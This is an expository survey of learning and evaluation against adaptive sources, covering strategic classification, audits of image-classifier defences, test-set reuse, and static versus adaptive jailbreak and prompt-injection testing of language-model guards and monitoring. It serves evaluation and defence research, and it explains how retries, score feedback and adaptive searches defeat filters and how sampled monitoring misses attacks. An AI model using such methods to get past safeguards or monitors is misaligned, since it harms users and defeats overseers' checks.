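This result answered a question that *Online Learning* (2011) had raised. The reference distribution need not be uniform, but the learner has to know it to choose the stand-ins, so the method cannot be applied directly by someone who does not know where inputs normally fall. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) also assumes a known reference distribution.

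### Abstaining when an adversary injects inputs

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a stream of independent draws from a distribution D in which an adversary can replace the draw in any round with an input of its choice. One classifier in the class determines every label. The learner may predict or abstain in each round, and is never told which inputs were injected. Its combined error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on inputs drawn from D. Abstentions on injected inputs are not counted.

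For thresholds, abstention defeats the midpoint attack. The learner abstains whenever an input falls between the largest input labelled 1 and the smallest labelled 0, so it never makes a wrong prediction. Injected inputs have correct labels and can only narrow this gap. The symmetry argument for independent inputs therefore still holds, and the learner abstains on fewer than 28 independent inputs on average in a million rounds.

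Edelman and Goel prove that other classes of VC dimension 1 are much harder. In their example, the inputs are the nodes of a tree and each classifier labels the nodes on one path from the root +1 and all others −1. With T = 10,000 rounds, the adversary picks a random path and divides the rounds into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are random draws from 100 children of the current path node, one of which is the next node on the path. One secretly chosen block contains the independent draws from D, and the adversary injects the inputs in the other 99.

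The learner cannot tell which block is real, so each abstention has a 1% chance of counting. Until the next path node has appeared, predicting −1 for an unfamiliar child is wrong with a probability of at least 1%. The best strategy against this adversary is to abstain on unfamiliar children until that node appears, which gives an expected combined error of about 44. A learner that knew D would abstain without penalty in the 99 injected blocks and predict −1 for unfamiliar children in the real one, making at most one mistake.

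In general, the lower bound is of order √T when D is unknown, and an earlier algorithm matches it up to logarithmic factors for every class of VC dimension 1. When the learner has full access to D, the combined error for VC dimension d is at most of order d² log T. The adversary in the lower bound fixes its whole plan in advance, so the difficulty comes from not knowing D rather than from the adversary's reactions to the learner.

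Edelman and Goel give the first upper bound for half-planes that doesn't require knowing D. It is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Their learner keeps a score that measures how uncertain pairs of past examples would be if it set them aside. It predicts only if a wrong prediction would lower the score by at least α, and otherwise abstains. A larger α allows fewer mistakes but more abstentions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes at most T²/α mistakes and at most √α penalized abstentions, and both bounds equal T^(2/3) when α = T^(4/3).

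At a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the rounds, though the omitted factors could be large. The bound is still notable because half-planes cannot be learned reliably in a related offline setting, where an adversary adds correctly labelled examples to make the learner fail on a chosen test input. That adversary may use many examples to cause one error, which here would add little to the combined error. Nobody knows whether half-spaces in three or more dimensions allow a combined error that grows more slowly than T.

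The outcome depends on there being no penalty for abstaining on injected inputs. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) instead assigns a fixed loss c < ½ to every abstention. Its regret bound is of order L log T/(1 − 2c), which grows much more slowly than √T but requires L to be finite.

### People who respond to each new classifier

In online strategic classification, the source sends a person in each round, who responds to the current classifier. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) describes the possible moves with a graph that links each set of features to the sets a person with those features could adopt. As in the one-shot setting, people move only if it gets them accepted, and moving does not change their true label. The learner sees the altered features and the true label but not the original features, so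 it often can't tell how another classifier would have done.

The source must pick a person after seeing the learner's probabilities but before the learner draws a classifier. The learner then shows the drawn classifier to that person. If people see only the probabilities and respond to those, the regret can grow in proportion to T.

Suppose some classifier in a class of N makes no mistakes once people have responded to it. Hutton and colleagues' learner keeps a list of the classifiers that could still be perfect. In each round, it accepts everyone with a small probability p and otherwise uses a random classifier from the list. When it accepts everyone, nobody needs to move, so the round reveals the person's original features. The learner can then delete every classifier that would have been wrong.

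If a share q of the listed classifiers would be wrong about a person, one drawn at random errs with probability q, and accepting everyone would remove all the wrong ones from the list. Accepting everyone therefore shortens the list most when the risk of a mistake is highest. The expected number of mistakes is at most about pT + (ln N)/p, which is of order √(T ln N) for the best p. For N = 1,000 classifiers and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 520 mistakes. A learner that saw the original features could follow the majority of the listed classifiers in every round and make at most 9 mistakes.

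Much of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose a person can start at any of n points u₁ to uₙ, and from uᵢ can move to any of n destinations p₁ to pₙ except pᵢ. Classifier j accepts only pⱼ. The source secretly picks i and keeps sending an unqualified person from uᵢ. Classifier i rejects this person, but any other classifier j accepts them at pⱼ. Even though L = 1, the learner sees only pⱼ and so rules out only one classifier per mistake.

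Accepting everyone would reveal uᵢ, so whenever the learner gives such revealing rules a probability of at least about 1/√T, the source sends a different person, one whom those rules misclassify. Hutton and colleagues prove that any learner's expected number of mistakes is then at least on the order of √T or n, whichever is smaller.

For general L, let k be the largest number of moves available to any person. The lower bound becomes the smaller of √(TL) and Lk, while the best deterministic upper bound is of order Lk log k. Randomisation can therefore help substantially only while T is below about Lk². With L = 1 and k = 1,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a randomised learner makes about 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds where a deterministic one may make 1,000, but this advantage is gone after a million rounds.

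When no classifier is perfect, performance is measured by regret, which is how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best fixed classifier would have made if people had responded to that classifier instead. Hutton and colleagues reduced the best known bound on regret from about T^(3/4) to order √(T log N), the same as in ordinary online learning. The earlier method learned only from rounds in which it accepted everyone, while the new one also learns from the people it rejects, whose features are unaltered.

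This rate requires a learner that is allowed to accept everyone, even if no classifier in the class does. A learner restricted to the class can have regret of order √(T log N) + N when T is large enough. The guarantees also assume that the learner knows which moves are possible. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that, without this knowledge, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to N, even when some classifier in the class is perfect.

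## Why held-out tests mislead when the source responds

Suppose a filter for forbidden requests makes no mistakes in 10,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate were p, it would pass such a test with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. (Hoeffding's bound, which does not exploit the absence of failures, would only put it below 1.2%.)

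The same formula describes a source that makes 10,000 independent attempts against a filter with that failure rate. The filter blocks all of them with probability 5%, so at least one succeeds with probability 95%. The test does not show whether the true rate is far below 0.03%. The tester would need about 584,000 trials without a filter failure to be 95% confident that the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts is at most 5%.

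### Repeated attempts and search

Retrying is most effective against a classifier that makes random choices. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that got the same unaltered image wrong in 5% to 10% of attempts. Someone who kept submitting that image would have a 95% chance of at least one error after 29 attempts at the 10% rate, or 59 at the 5% rate. Averaging over more random samples could reduce the error rate, but each answer would take more computation.

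A source that learns from each answer may need far fewer attempts than one that guesses at random. Suppose an input has 14 yes-or-no features and a classifier fails on exactly one of the 16,384 combinations. A test with 10,000 random inputs misses that combination 54% of the time, and a source that guesses at random needs 16,384 attempts on average. If the classifier also returns a score that rises with each feature that matches the failing combination, the source can change one feature at a time and find the combination within 15 attempts. Returning the score does not change the failure rate, so the held-out test cannot distinguish the two versions of the classifier.

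### Average error, fixed attacks and worst-case error

People often quote one of three quantities as the error rate of a system under attack. Suppose a forbidden request has ten possible phrasings and a filter can block any nine of them.

- The **average error** is 10% if requests use the ten phrasings equally often.
- The **error under a fixed list of attacks** is 0% if the tester tries three well-known phrasings and the filter blocks all three.
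- The **worst-case error** is 100%, because someone who knows the filter can always use the phrasing it lets through.

Robust error is the worst-case error averaged over inputs.

The gap between 0% and 100% comes from the order of choice. Let e(h, a) be the success rate of attack a against defence h. Then

max over a of min over h of e(h, a) ≤ min over h of max over a of e(h, a).

The attack comes first on the left side, so the defence can respond to it, while the defence comes first on the right. In the example, the left side is 0% and the right side is 100%. Testing against a public list of attacks tends to measure something closer to the left side, because developers can see the list when they design their defences.

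For each request, the filter could instead secretly pick a random phrasing to let through. Each attempt would then have a 10% chance of success, whichever side chose first. But the source could still retry, and 29 attempts would again give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the developer then changes the defence, a new adaptive attack must account for the change.

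They also recommend scoring each image by the best attack against it. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the test images, but on different halves. The classifier's accuracy is 50% under either attack, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image fools the classifier every time.

### Audits of image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

In the 2018 audit, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to protect image classifiers against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. They broke six completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

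The seven defences that failed had what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient that attacks usually follow missing, random or useless, but left the errors in place. Their developers had shown only that a particular search failed to find those errors.

Some test results can reveal this problem. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so the success rate should reach 100%. If it does not, the attack is faulty. The test is also suspect if random sampling finds errors that a gradient search misses, or if an attacker with less information does better than one with more.

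By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive testing, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 defences they examined. The table gives examples from both audits, with accuracy measured on images altered within each defence's stated limits.

| Audit | Defence | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
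| 2018 | PixelDefend, which "purifies" images | 46% | 9% |
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| 2020 | k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | Ensemble based on error-correcting codes | 57% | Below 5% |
| 2020 | Ensemble trained for diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| 2020 | Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |

The ensemble trained for diversity shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the tester's effort. As Tramèr and colleagues improved their search, the accuracy of the same ensemble fell from 48% to 26%, then to 20%, 10%, 7%, 5% and finally zero. Each figure was correct for the attack used, but only the last measured worst-case accuracy.

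Mixup inference still had 43.9% accuracy after the audit, but the same network had 42.5% without the defence. Nearly all of the resistance to attack therefore came from how the network was trained.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the audit does not show that every defence of the period would have failed. They reported results for every defence they had chosen. They also contacted the developers of all 13, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

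"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences it examined. A standard set of strong attacks such as AutoAttack therefore cannot replace an attack designed for the defence being tested.

### Static and adaptive tests of language systems

Similar gaps appear in systems built on large language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a model to break its developer's rules. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. For both, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

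In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) first tested two Gemini models on 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. The team then optimised new injections against Gemini 2.5, and the best succeeded in 94.6% of test conversations in a calendar scenario and 53.6% in an email scenario.

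The fixed set covered more tools and more kinds of private data than the two adaptive scenarios, so the 18% and 94.6% figures were not measured on the same cases. Both figures are for the model without the further safeguards in Google's products. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the strongest attack's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%, although the team cautions that this defence may be suited to its simple test setting.

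*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences. The comparison used the highest success rate of any static attack and of any adaptive attack against each defence. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static average.

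These increases may overstate the effect of adaptation. The static rates come from 420 cases, while the adaptive rates come from 40 that the researchers describe as a vulnerable subset, so some of the rise could come from the choice of cases. The adaptive rates for individual defences are also imprecise, since a measured rate of 50% on 40 cases has a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points either way.

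In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) report results for undefended models as well, which makes it easier to see what a defence adds. They tested Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests and responses, on a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model and attack | Success without a defence | Success with Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, precomputed attacks | 25.6% | 8.2% |
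| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first adaptive attack | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, second adaptive attack | 50.0% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2, first adaptive attack | 30.3% | 29.3% |
| GLM-5.2, second adaptive attack | 15.6% | 14.9% |
| Kimi K3, first adaptive attack | 19.4% | 16.6% |
| Kimi K3, second adaptive attack | 28.1% | 15.6% |

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the guard stopped about two thirds of the precomputed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but almost none of those from the first adaptive attack. The success rates on the other two models were much lower even without a defence. An adaptive success rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, defence and attack tested, not to another model that uses the same guard.

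*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had found success rates near zero.

An attack designed for a specific defence is sometimes weaker than one that isn't. Shi and colleagues compared adaptive and non-adaptive versions of three attacks on eight defences, and the non-adaptive version did better in eight of the 24 combinations. They suspect that some defences made successful attacks harder to find without removing the weakness, as in the image audits. A tester should run both kinds and report the higher success rate.

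New defences can still do well in their developers' adaptive tests. He and colleagues trained a defence that kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. But nearly all of the defences that the 2020 audit circumvented had also passed their developers' adaptive tests, which is a reason to wait for independent ones.

### When testers reuse a test set

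A researcher can also respond to a test set by measuring a model, changing it based on the score, and measuring it again on the same examples. The later models then depend on the test set, which violates the independence that Hoeffding's bound requires.

Suppose the labels of 10,000 test examples are fair coin tosses, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. A researcher submits 1,000 classifiers, each of which gives every input a fixed label chosen at random. The best of them will score about 51.6% by luck. For k classifiers fixed in advance, the largest gap between test score and true accuracy is of order √(log k / n), where n is the number of test examples.

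The researcher can use the results to build one more classifier that scores much higher. It reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000.

1. A random classifier's score typically differs from 50% by about 0.4 percentage points. After the reversals, each classifier is therefore right on a given test example with probability of about 50.4%.
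2. On average, 504 of the 1,000 votes on a test example are correct. The standard deviation is about 15.8 votes, so the average is about a quarter of a standard deviation above a tie.
3. The majority is therefore right on about 60% of the test examples. On new examples, it is right only half the time.

When k is much smaller than n, the inflation is about √(k/n)/π, which is 10 percentage points here. This grows much faster with k than √(log k / n) does. With 100 classifiers instead of 1,000, the vote would still score about 53%.

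Reporting less about each score limits the damage but does not prevent it, because the researcher only needs to know whether each classifier scored above 50%. A thousand yes-or-no answers can lead a researcher to at most 2^1,000 final classifiers. Applying Hoeffding's bound to all of them at once gives a margin of about 18.7 percentage points with 95% confidence, which is also of order √(k/n). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of argument to show that short answers protect a test set.

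### Adding noise to the scores

Adding random noise to test scores makes it harder to learn which classifiers happen to suit the test set. In the example, suppose every score includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The researcher will then often reverse the wrong classifiers, because the scores without noise vary by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. The majority vote scores about 52.4% on the test set instead of 60%, and the researcher would need about 17,000 classifiers to reach 60%. The noise also makes every score less precise, including those of classifiers that weren't tuned to the test set.

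The general theory behind this uses differential privacy, which requires that changing any one test example barely changes the probabilities of the answers. A researcher who sees only such answers cannot fit a model closely to individual test examples.

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, limits overfitting to the test set by revealing little about it unless necessary. It compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the test set. If the two are close, it only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns a noisy estimate of the test accuracy. The method can handle a number of queries exponential in n, as long as the researcher overfits at most on the order of n² times. Dwork and colleagues also cite a result that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries from an adversary who knows the data distribution.

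Competitions mainly need to rank the best entries, so they can protect a test set more simply. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a leaderboard that announces a new score only when a team beats its previous best by a clear margin. Random classifiers rarely do this, so a team using the majority-vote trick gets very little information. The method also worked well on real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website.

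The error bound for this leaderboard shrinks as 1/n^(1/3), and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improves this to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness. At n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are 4.6 and 2.5 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is why it can avoid the general limit on adaptive queries.

### Replications of image benchmarks

Ordinary research seems to damage a test set much less than the majority-vote trick does. Researchers had used the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for years when, in 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new ones, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images.

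Reusing the old test sets did not seem to be the main cause. Models that did better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones, and by a larger margin. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test sets, the later models should have lost much of their advantage on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The models' exact accuracy was therefore less reliable than their ranking, even though nobody had deliberately changed the images to cause errors.

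### Weak and costly attackers

The success rate of the strongest known attack can overstate how often real attacks will succeed, since most attackers have limited skill, money and access. On Gemini 2.5, the weakest of the three adaptive attacks succeeded in 4.2% of test conversations in the email scenario and never succeeded in the calendar scenario, so an attacker who could use only that method would usually fail.

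But an expensive search can cost the attacker little per victim if the result can be reused. Shi and colleagues found that constructing a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. They optimised each injection to work across many conversations, without knowing the private data they would contain. If an injection succeeds 70% of the time and each success is worth one cent, the attacker recovers $10 after about 1,430 attempts. A defence that raised the cost of the search to $10,000 would raise the number of attempts needed to break even to about 1.43 million. This would deter an attacker who could reach only a few thousand people, even if the worst-case success rate stayed the same.

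A tester can include the attacker's budget in the claim, such as "no success within 5,000 queries". This is more useful than calling the attacker weak, and other people can check it. Nasr and colleagues distinguish defences that would take more computation to break than any current technology can provide from those that a cluster of graphics processors could break in a day, and they do not count the latter as secure. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

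A limit on an attacker's resources that seemed realistic during testing may also become too low later, because the attacker may find a faster method or copy someone else's result.

### Random tests, attacks, certificates and monitoring

A random test estimates the average failure rate for inputs from the same source as the test inputs. That is enough for a camera with random sensor noise, which does not change when the classifier does, but not for the institution in the earlier coaching example, whose applicants changed their scores in response to its threshold.

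A successful adaptive attack proves that a failure exists and gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, while an unsuccessful one shows only that this attacker did not find a failure. Testers may share the same ideas, and nobody can sample at random from the attacks that future attackers might invent, so ten failed attacks cannot be treated as ten random trials. A failed search by skilled people with a large budget is some evidence of robustness, but it does not give a confidence interval.

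Certificates, such as those from randomised smoothing, can rule out failures that no tester has found. But certified accuracy is still an average over test inputs. If 49% of test images have a certificate, an attacker who can choose the starting image may use one without a certificate. A certificate also doesn't cover changes larger than its radius or of a different kind.

Shi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal worst-case guarantees were available only for small models in toy settings. For systems like Gemini, they recommended combining training with safeguards outside the model, such as limits on what it can do after reading untrusted data. Such limits can prevent some harm even when the model follows an injected instruction.

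Monitoring after deployment shows how real users and attackers behave, which no earlier test can do, but it may miss rare failures or find them too late. Suppose a system handles a million requests a day and reviewers read a random 1% of them. If 50 attacks succeed that day, the reviewers have a 60% chance of seeing none of them. They can catch more by concentrating on suspicious requests, but attackers can learn what looks suspicious.

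Le and colleagues use monitoring to update the defence. A language model judges each completed task, and the system turns every failure that the judge recognises into a written rule for later tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this reduced the success rates of the two adaptive attacks from 98.0% and 50.0% to 17.8% and 7.8%. However, the system learns only after an attack has succeeded, which may be too late if the harm is irreversible, and it learns nothing from failures that the judge misses. Attackers can also influence the interactions that produce the rules, and Le and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can poison the memories of similar systems. Each new rule also changes the defence, so an adaptive test of an earlier version may not apply to the current one.
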